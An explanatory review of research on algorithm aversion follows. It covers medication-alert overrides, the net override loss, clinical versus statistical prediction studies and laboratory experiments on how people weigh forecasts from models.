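# Measured harms from clinicians and forecasters discounting accurate algorithmic advice

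## How discounting advice can cause harm, and how the harm is calculated

Doctors, judges and managers now make many decisions with advice from a formula. Prescribing software checks doses, risk scores estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, and statistical models forecast demand for a product. They often set this advice aside, even when it is more accurate on average than their own judgment. Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, and some have tried to measure the resulting injuries, missed diagnoses, crimes, poor hires and forecast errors.

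*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses a well-documented case. A 33-year-old man with epilepsy went into hospital because his seizures had become more frequent. His doctors controlled them and planned to send him home on 500 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, once a day. The hospital's ordering software filled in "three times daily" by default, and the resident who wrote the discharge prescription did not notice. Because the dose was far above normal, the software displayed a warning, which the resident overrode. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a similar warning, and the community pharmacy did not question the prescription. The man took three times the intended dose for two days, until his mother noticed he had difficulty walking and contacted the medical team. He suffered temporary drug toxicity.

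The warning was correct, and following it would very probably have prevented his toxicity. Losses like this are the main reason people give for raising users' trust in decision aids. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which patients die because a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get people to accept more advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes two: giving users some control over the output and making the model easier to understand.

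Excessive trust can also leave people performing worse than either they or the AI system would alone, as *Beyond Predictions* (2025) points out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that experiments have found people trusting computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others. The case for raising trust therefore depends on how much people lose by rejecting good advice, minus how much they save by rejecting bad advice. Encouraging trust may be worthwhile if the net loss is large, even if it leads to some blind acceptance, but it does harm if overriding the advice helps on balance.

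### The basic terms

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, score, alert or recommendation that a formula or AI system gives to a person who makes the final decision. The phenytoin warning, which came from a simple dose rule, counts as advice, and so does the output of a neural network that reads scans.

Discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, and it can be partial. If a forecaster estimates 100 units, sees a model's forecast of 200 and settles on 120, they have moved a fifth of the way toward the model's forecast. Researchers call that fraction the weight of advice, one of the standard measures in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Whether a fifth is too little depends on how accurate the forecaster and the model are.

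An override is a recorded decision that goes against the advice. A clinician can take an alert seriously and still override it for a better reason, so an override doesn't always involve discounting. It can also involve little judgment. Baysari and colleagues observed and interviewed prescribers and found that the doctors who received alerts were often not the ones who had decided on the drug.

The best reason to override a model is usually that the person has facts about the case that the model lacks. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken an unusually high dose for years without trouble, while the alert software has only the dose and a reference range.

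Underreliance is rejecting or underweighting advice when following it would have given a better result. Overreliance is following wrong advice when the person could have done better. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that may not match it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. Their review covers 22 experiments that measured whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. Seven reported that an intervention improved this ability, and five reported that an intervention made it worse. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so their results may not apply to doctors or judges.

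### Accuracy gap, override rate and net override loss

Discussions of algorithm aversion often confuse three figures. The accuracy gap is how much more often the model is right than the person working alone. The override rate is the share of cases in which the person decides against the advice. The net override loss is how much better the results in the overridden cases would have been if the person had followed the advice. Only the net override loss measures the harm from overriding, and a negative figure means that overriding helped.

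Suppose two hospitals use the same tool. At each hospital, it gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 patients and is right for 800. Clinicians at each hospital override the advice for 200 patients. Because the advice is yes or no, an override is right exactly when the advice is wrong.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Tool was right in the overridden cases | 130 | 90 |
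| Clinicians were right in the overridden cases | 70 | 110 |
| Net override loss, in correct decisions | 60 | −20 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 82% |

Hospital A ends up with 800 − 130 + 70 = 740 correct decisions, and Hospital B with 800 − 90 + 110 = 820. The override rate is 20% at both, so an administrator who had only that figure could not tell that overrides reduced the number of correct decisions at Hospital A and increased it at Hospital B.

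The harm can't be calculated from the accuracy gap between clinicians and the tool either. Suppose clinicians at both hospitals are right on 700 patients when they work alone, ten percentage points below the tool. Overrides lower accuracy by six points at Hospital A and raise it by two at Hospital B, whereas multiplying the gap by the override rate would give a loss of two points at both. The multiplication fails because clinicians do not choose at random which advice to reject. For yes-or-no advice, the net override loss is *n*(2*q* − 1), where *n* is the number of overrides and *q* is the share of them in which the tool was right. The loss is zero when *q* is one half, however accurate the tool is on other patients. Clinicians who overrode 200 patients at random would face a *q* of 0.8 and end at 68% accuracy. Those at Hospital A did better, so they had some sense of where the tool was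 weak, but not enough to justify 200 overrides.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a method for measuring the loss from relying poorly on AI advice. They look only at cases where the person's first judgment differs from the AI recommendation, and they define the reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI in those cases. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever has the better expected payoff, the first judgment or the AI recommendation. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

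The two hospitals illustrate the split between reliance loss and discrimination loss. Suppose the clinicians' first judgments differ from the tool's advice on 400 patients, and the tool is right on 250 of these and the clinicians on 150. Suppose also that a careful reader of the charts could sort the 400 into a group of 250, on whom the tool is right four times in five, and a group of 150, on whom it is right one time in three. The ideal policy follows the tool in the larger group and overrides it in the smaller one, which gives 850 correct decisions out of 1,000. A clinician who makes 200 overrides makes 50 too many and can reach 820 at best. Hospital B reaches 820, so its whole shortfall of 30 is reliance loss. Hospital A falls short by 110, of which 30 is reliance loss and 80 is discrimination loss.

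By Guo and colleagues' definition, clinicians at both hospitals underrely on the tool, because they follow it in 50% of disagreements and the ideal is 62.5%. Yet banning overrides would limit both hospitals to the tool's own 800 correct decisions, which is 60 more than Hospital A makes now but 20 fewer than Hospital B makes. Hospital A could gain up to 110 by choosing better which cases to override.

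Some evidence suggests that which recommendations people accept matters more than how much they trust the algorithm overall. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as humans. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of the payoff they lost. Most of the loss came from accepting its recommendations on the wrong questions. In another experiment they reanalyzed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human judgment, and the participants would have done well by simply following the AI.

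### Why accuracy is not yet harm

The table counts every error as equal, and in medicine errors seldom are. A standard way to weigh them starts from the level of risk at which a person would choose to act. In the example that *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives, a man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, and would decline one below that. At exactly 20% the two choices are equally good to him. Since the odds at that point are one to four, he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test then follows from this formula, where *n* is the number of patients and *p* the threshold risk:

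net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If all 200 overrides at Hospital B were dismissed cancer warnings, the clinicians would have spared 110 patients an unnecessary biopsy and missed 90 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as four unnecessary biopsies, the missed cancers count as much as 360 unnecessary biopsies, against 110 avoided. The overrides would therefore have done serious net harm even though they raised accuracy by two points. The same weighting can also favor the clinician, because dismissing a batch of warnings does no net harm if at most one in five of them is correct. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, states that the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases.

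Many errors also never reach the patient, or reach the patient and do little damage. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's former Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, 66 million of them potentially clinically significant. In the phenytoin case, a relative noticed the problem within days. A similar error in 2013 caused serious harm, according to a book by the physician Robert Wachter, as retold in EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons. A default unit in the ordering software turned one antibiotic pill for a 16-year-old into 38.5 pills, and the physician dismissed the overdose alert, assuming it was another irrelevant one. The patient took all the pills, had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. An override log would show little difference between this case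 and the phenytoin case.

Such cases show that dismissing a warning can injure someone, but not how often it does. Estimating that rate requires reviewing a large number of overrides, including routine ones. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden medication alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were clinically appropriate. The reviewers identified seven adverse drug events in this sample, and such events were more likely after an inappropriate override.

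### Why the other outcome is hard to observe

The net override loss compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had followed the advice, but nobody can observe both outcomes. For some decisions this matters little. If a radiologist dismisses a suspicious area on a scan and a later biopsy finds cancer, the override was wrong, because the cancer was there whatever the radiologist decided. Treatment decisions are harder to assess because they change the outcome. A patient who receives antibiotics after a sepsis warning and stays well may never have been in danger, or may have stayed well because of the warning.

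A related difficulty is that some decisions determine whether an outcome is recorded at all. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the same problem at a microlending company. When loan officers approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right. When they refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The repayment of similar-looking borrowers is an unreliable substitute, because the officers may have refused those applicants for reasons missing from the data.

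In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 948 bail hearings from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a recommendation from a risk formula. The judge went against the recommendation in 232 hearings, or 24%. In 162 of these, the judge required no deposit although the formula favored cash bail, and the records can show what those people went on to do. In the other 70, the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, and how those people would have behaved without it is unknown. Statistical methods can limit how much such missing outcomes could change the results, and in this trial they were enough to show that following the formula in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

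### What different studies can measure

Studies that compare experts with statistical formulas measure the gap in accuracy, and the formulas usually do at least as well. These studies do not show what experts would do with the formulas' advice. Laboratory experiments can show how people use advice, because the researchers know the right answer and record people's estimates before and after the advice, but the participants are mostly volunteers with little at stake. Experiments that give clinicians AI advice on test cases study people with the relevant expertise, usually without putting any patient's care at risk.

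Records from practice cover decisions with real stakes, but with weaker controls. Hospital alert logs give override rates for very large numbers of decisions, and reviewers can judge from the charts which overrides were appropriate. Studies that follow patients after clinicians depart from a risk score measure injury and death directly, but those patients may already have differed from patients whose clinicians followed the score. Selective labels are the biggest problem in court, hiring and child-protection records. They are much less of a problem for company and weather-service forecasts, because sales and weather are observed whichever forecast people used, so analysts can score the model's original forecast against the adjusted one. Field trials that change how far people follow advice, and then compare the results, come closest to measuring how much harm greater reliance would prevent.

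## Accuracy comparisons between experts and statistical formulas

Most of the evidence that formulas are more accurate than experts comes from studies in which the experts never saw the formula's answer. An expert and a formula predict the same cases separately, and researchers compare both sets of predictions with what happened. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the comparisons that existed by then, about 20 in all. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) states that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Meehl had originally counted one comparison as a win for the experts, but a statistical error had inflated their result, and the two methods were equally accurate.

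### How the comparisons work

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out Meehl's conditions for comparing experts with formulas. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, must have a short list of possible answers. The expert and the formula must have the same information, in a form that a machine can process. The formula combines this information by fixed steps and the expert by judgment. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, so his conclusion does not cover them.

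The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He chose 21 factors, such as age, offense and work history, and counted how many were favorable for each man. Recht reports that of 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors, only one committed another crime, while 19 of 25 men with fewer than five did. According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which men would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail. Unlike the count, the psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

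Later researchers often gave the experts more information than the formula. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only the high-school record and an aptitude test. The counselors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

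A 1941 study by Wittman covered 343 patients with schizophrenia who received electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, some as subjective as a judgment of character type. The scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have in about 81% of cases, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their colleagues' predictions look more accurate. The scale relied on much the same kind of clinical impressions that psychiatrists used every day, so its advantage came from how it combined them.

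### How often formulas win

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), combined the studies of human health and behavior that they could find and concluded that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who describe the same analysis in more detail, report that it covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and business failures. A method counted as more accurate in a study only if its advantage was at least roughly equivalent to getting 60% of predictions right instead of 50%. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

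In every study, the experts had all the information the formula had, and in most studies they had more. Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify fields in which experts were more accurate than formulas, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight results to a combination of chance and the experts' extra information. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas.

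Ægisdóttir and colleagues obtained similar results in 2006 for predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of their 48 comparisons, clinicians in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. The statistical predictions were 13% more accurate on average.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the main evidence on hiring and university admissions. It analyzed 17 studies with 25 separate samples, measuring accuracy by the correlation between predictions and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Formulas had an average correlation of .44 with job performance, compared with .28 for experts who knew the job and the organization. For university grades, the averages were .58 for formulas and .48 for experts. For other academic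 outcomes, such as completing a degree, they were nearly equal, at .47 and .46.

Before any statistical correction, experts predicted better than the formulas in only one of the 25 samples, which had 38 students. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage in these uncorrected results because researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same people whose performance they then predicted. The strictest correction for this removed the formulas' lead on two of the five outcomes but did not put the experts ahead on either.

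A form of the selective labels problem affects these studies too, because employers see the job performance only of people they hire. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to adjust for this but expected that adjusting would widen the formulas' lead. That is less certain where employers hired people based on the experts' own ratings. The people hired would then all have fairly high ratings, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower their correlation with job performance, even if the experts were good at weeding out weak applicants.

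Results in medicine are more mixed. *Statistical Prediction Versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) lists heart attacks among the events that formulas have predicted better than experts. In pooled results from 12 studies of intensive care, however, doctors were better than scoring systems at predicting in the first 24 hours which patients would die. Some of this lead may be artificial, since doctors also help decide when to withdraw life support and can bring about the deaths they expect. Simple rules for diagnosing particular diseases have also rarely beaten doctors' judgment in the few direct comparisons. Often one method ruled out disease in more patients but also missed more cases, so which was better depended on how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

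### Why simple formulas do well

Recht argues that the way researchers score these contests almost guarantees that statistics will win. They judge each method by its average score over many cases. Suppose that *N* is the number of cases, *n*ₓ is the number that share the same recorded facts *x*, and *q*ₓ is the share of those in which the outcome occurs. If *S*(*p*, *y*) is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), then:

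average score = Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ × *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

Cases with the same recorded facts must receive the same prediction, *p*ₓ. The best *p*ₓ then depends only on the scoring rule and on *q*ₓ, a statistic about similar cases.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A doctor who tries to pick out the 30 who will not recover, without any further information, will on average be right about 49 of the 70 who recover and 9 of the 30 who do not, or 58 in all. By trying to treat each patient as an individual, the doctor makes 12 fewer correct predictions than the rule.

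This argument concerns the best possible rule, but nobody knows the true values of *q*ₓ in advance. A real formula may be inaccurate because it uses too few facts or too many, or because the population has changed. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about this in hiring, because the qualities jobs require have changed little and a formula's predictions remain useful even when its weights are somewhat out of date.

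Experts also lose to formulas because they are inconsistent. A manager may give great weight to past achievements for one applicant and little weight for the next. To measure the effect of this inconsistency, psychologists have calculated the average weight an expert gives each fact and built a formula that applies those weights to every case. If the expert's departures from the average reflected real insight, the expert should be more accurate than the formula. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an experiment in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. For all 80, the formula built from the student's judgments was more accurate than the student.

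Formulas modeled on experts' judgments usually beat the experts themselves, but Dawes found one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the formulas modeled on them 72%. When another researcher reanalyzed the data after correcting for some extreme values, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were modeled on. The simplest formula, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

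Experts may also respond to irrelevant information. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that a candidate's personality or manner may influence assessors even when it has no bearing on later performance. Such traits don't affect a formula's result unless someone includes them as inputs.

Dawes's best-known finding is that a formula's weights do not need to be very accurate. What Dawes calls a proper linear model multiplies each fact by the weight that gives the best predictions and adds up the results. An improper one takes its weights from another source, such as an expert's habits, or gives every fact the same weight. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also tried random weights, after making sure that each fact counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of the examples.

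| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fit weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

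Random weights beat the average judge in all four examples, and equal weights beat the best-fit weights in three. Best-fit weights can do badly on new cases because they partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to calculate them. Dawes estimated that they need at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula to outperform equal weights. The last row is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because the admissions committee's .19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had already chosen to admit.

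Equal weights work because different weightings of the same facts give similar answers. If two facts are unrelated to each other, a formula that counts the first twice as heavily as the second has a correlation of .80 with one that does the reverse. Adding up several weak predictors also produces a stronger one. For *M* facts on a common scale, the equally weighted total has this correlation with the outcome:

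correlation = (sum of each fact's correlation with the outcome) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation among the facts. Three facts that each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with one another have a combined correlation with the outcome of .90 / √4.2, or about .44. The common scale is essential because otherwise a test score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average between 0 and 4. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas.

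Experts can still be needed to supply the information a formula uses. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

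### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of how an expert might beat a formula. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. If the professor has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows that will ignore the table. The broken leg is a clear case of private information, a rare fact that the formula lacks and that is enough to decide the prediction.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts. But as Recht explains, he thought their claims to have found an exception should be tested like any other prediction. Researchers should record each time a clinician says a case is different and count how often the clinician is right. If the clinician is right less often than the table in those cases, the clinician should follow the table. This comparison amounts to measuring the net override loss.

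Comparisons of experts and formulas provide only indirect evidence on how often experts find a real exception. If decisive facts unavailable to the formula were common, experts with extra information should have won many more than 8 of the 136 studies. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that separates the part of an expert's accuracy that a formula can reproduce from the part it cannot, which is usually zero or very small. Sarbin's counselors gained nothing overall from their interviews, although an interview is a good chance to learn something unusual about a student.

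The experts may have had some useful insights, but this evidence shows that those insights were too few or too unreliable to make up for their other mistakes. Much of the extra information in these studies, such as hobbies, personality scores and interview impressions, was also unlike a broken leg. It may be slightly informative about many people, but it rarely settles any one case, and it may even make predictions worse if the expert gives it too much weight.

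Newer AI systems may reduce the amount of information that only experts have. Early formulas could use only facts that someone had turned into numbers or categories. Recht points out that large language models can process detailed electronic health records, so they can use a doctor's written note about a broken leg. They still can't use what a patient says at the bedside unless someone records it.

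The results of comparisons between AI systems and physicians depend partly on whether the cases are written vignettes or real patients. Whoever writes a vignette has already selected the findings and put them into words, which is the part of the work that Dawes thought people did best. The physician and the AI system then have the same information, and the comparison tests only how well they combine it. With real patients, a physician can ask another question or notice how someone walks, so an AI system's lead on vignettes may shrink or disappear.

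### What the accuracy gap means for advice

The accuracy gap between experts and formulas equals the loss from discounting only if people have a formula and ignore it completely. Dawes describes a case close to this at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better than that formula. If the staff went back to unaided judgment, they probably replaced a few obvious errors with a larger number of less obvious ones.

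A hiring example from Kuncel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the harm that ignoring a formula can do. When an employer hires 30% of applicants, tests and interviews help it hire more people who perform acceptably. Combining the results by judgment instead of by formula loses about a quarter of that benefit. This estimate comes from correlations and a standard table, not from following employers who rejected a formula's recommendations.

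Most people who receive advice follow it only in part. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula to screen out weaker applicants and then used judgment to choose among the rest. They probably lost less accuracy than they would have by using judgment alone, because the formula had already made some of the decisions.

Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction but the formula had to predict every case, since the clinicians might have skipped the hardest ones. Their results therefore do not show how well clinicians would do if they could leave most cases to the formula and override it in the rest. At the two hospitals in the earlier example, the clinicians were equally accurate on their own, but with the tool's advice they were less accurate than the tool at one hospital and more accurate at the other, because they overrode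 it in different cases.

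## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh forecasts from algorithms

In laboratory experiments, researchers show participants a model's forecast, or let them choose whether to use one, and calculate how much accuracy or money participants lose by discounting it.

### Measuring the weight of advice

The standard experiment has three steps. A participant makes an estimate, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, then sees an estimate from another person or a model, and then makes a second estimate. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

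weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it fully has a weight of 1. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually set their weights to 0 and 1, respectively. The weight is undefined for anyone whose first estimate already matched the advice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people typically move their estimates only 30% to 35% of the way toward advice. Moving halfway would generally be more accurate when the adviser is a randomly chosen person.

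### What a low weight costs

The cost of a low weight depends on how accurate the person and the advice are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither is biased, so that their errors average out to zero. Let *s*ₕ be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors, *s*ₐ the spread of the advice's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the mean squared error of the final estimate is:

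(1 − *w*)² × *s*ₕ² + *w*² × *s*ₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × *s*ₕ × *s*ₐ

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

best weight = (*s*ₕ² − *r* × *s*ₕ × *s*ₐ) / (*s*ₕ² + *s*ₐ² − 2*r* × *s*ₕ × *s*ₐ)

The table applies these formulas to a person whose errors have a spread of 10 and a model whose errors have a spread of 5.

| Weight on the model's advice | Mean squared error if *r* = 0 | Mean squared error if *r* = 0.5 |
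|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 51.25 | 61.75 |
| 0.5 | 31.25 | 43.75 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

With unrelated errors, the best weight on the model's forecast is 0.8. A person who moves 30% of the way toward that forecast nearly halves their squared error, but it is still more than two and a half times the minimum. Adopting the model's forecast outright raises the squared error only from the minimum of 20 to 25. The person's own estimate still has some value, since any weight on the model between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller error than the model alone.

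If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model's forecast is 1 and the person's estimate adds nothing. Correlations like this are likely when the person and the model use the same data. People may fail to allow for the overlap, a mistake called correlation neglect. In the table, someone who wrongly assumed that the errors were unrelated would choose a weight of 0.8 and have a squared error of 28 instead of 25. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes correlation neglect in a model of how people combine AI recommendations with their own information.

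Giving advice a low weight adds much less error when the adviser is no more accurate than the person. If the errors of both have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 50, compared with 58 for a weight of 0.3.

Average weights can also understate the loss. If everyone in the first example moves 30% of the way toward the advice, the mean squared error is 51.25. If three people in ten adopt the advice fully and the other seven ignore it, the average weight is still 0.3, but the mean squared error is 77.5.

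### Rejecting a model after seeing it make mistakes

The experiments that made algorithm aversion well known had participants choose between forecasts rather than weigh them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants bet on either a statistical model or a person. In the first, 361 people in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers. They predicted real students' class ranks from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, and the model used the same facts.

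Some participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw how accurate their own forecasts were, how accurate the model's were, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for 10 more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Two other studies used the same task, and across the three studies people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. The remaining two studies asked people online to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

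In all four studies that tested this, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, had seen it do better.

The larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, repeated the smaller one because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. *Reproducing the original findings*, an independent reanalysis of the larger study's raw data, confirms the result and reports how many people in each group chose the model.

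| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

These participants had to accept or reject the model completely, so the accuracy gap directly measures their loss. The model earned about 20 cents more than the participant on a single forecast worth up to $1. If the people who bet on themselves were typical forecasters, the group that had not seen the model's results lost an average of about 8.5 cents per person, and the group that had seen them lost about 11.5 cents. Seeing the model make mistakes therefore added only about 3 cents to the average loss, and most of the loss came from an initial reluctance to use the model.

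Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the control group expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and it got about six. But the group also overestimated people, expecting them to get about 17 exactly right when they got about two. In the student task, participants thought they were better than the model at detecting exceptions. They had little chance of finding a real one, because they had no information about the students that wasn't also available to the model.

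### Letting people adjust the model

Participants were much more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 laboratory participants to predict high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. They told participants that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose it. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

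In a second study, 816 people online could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with about 70% when they could adjust them. The share was nearly as high when adjustments were limited to 2 percentiles as when the limit was 10. In both studies, participants who could make adjustments had smaller errors and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model.

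This preference may have little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary study, participants also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

One group in the first study saw the model's forecast for each student before making their own, and could use it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. That is roughly the difference we would expect if they had made their own estimates first and then moved 56% of the way to the model's. The usual three-step experiment has people commit to an estimate before they see the advice, so it may produce lower weights than people would give advice they saw first.

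### Preferring advice from algorithms

Logg and colleagues tested whether people follow advice more or less when they think it comes from an algorithm. The advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming either from people or from an algorithm that averaged people's estimates. Everyone doing a task saw the same numbers, and only the description differed. In the first two tasks below, accurate answers gave participants a chance to win $10.

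| Task | Participants | Weight if described as an algorithm's | Weight if described as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one person would find another attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave more weight to the algorithm in all three tasks. When Logg and colleagues described the third experiment to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, the researchers on average predicted the opposite result.

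Yet the participants discounted the algorithm. In a further experiment with 671 people, one group saw an estimate from a randomly chosen person and the other saw an algorithm's average of 314 people's estimates. The best weight is 0.5 for the single person's estimate and almost exactly 1 for the average. Participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the average a weight of 0.34.

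These weights imply that people lost more by discounting the algorithm, even though they followed it more. If everyone's errors are unrelated and have the same spread, someone who moves 34% of the way to the average keeps about 44% of their original squared error, while adopting the average would have left less than 1%. On the same assumptions, someone who moves 24% of the way to the other person's estimate keeps about 64%, while the best possible weighting would have left 50%. The real losses were probably smaller, because people guessing from the same photograph tend to make similar mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

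### Why the results seem to conflict

Participants in the 2015 experiments who had not yet seen how the model performed either preferred it or were about evenly split. Many researchers have nevertheless cited these experiments as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues also tested people before they had any feedback, so their results are compatible with the 2015 results.

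People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no feedback, and 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant's forecast, compared with 66% who bet on it over their own. People who reject a model in favor of their own judgment may therefore be doing so because they overrate themselves, not because they particularly dislike algorithms.

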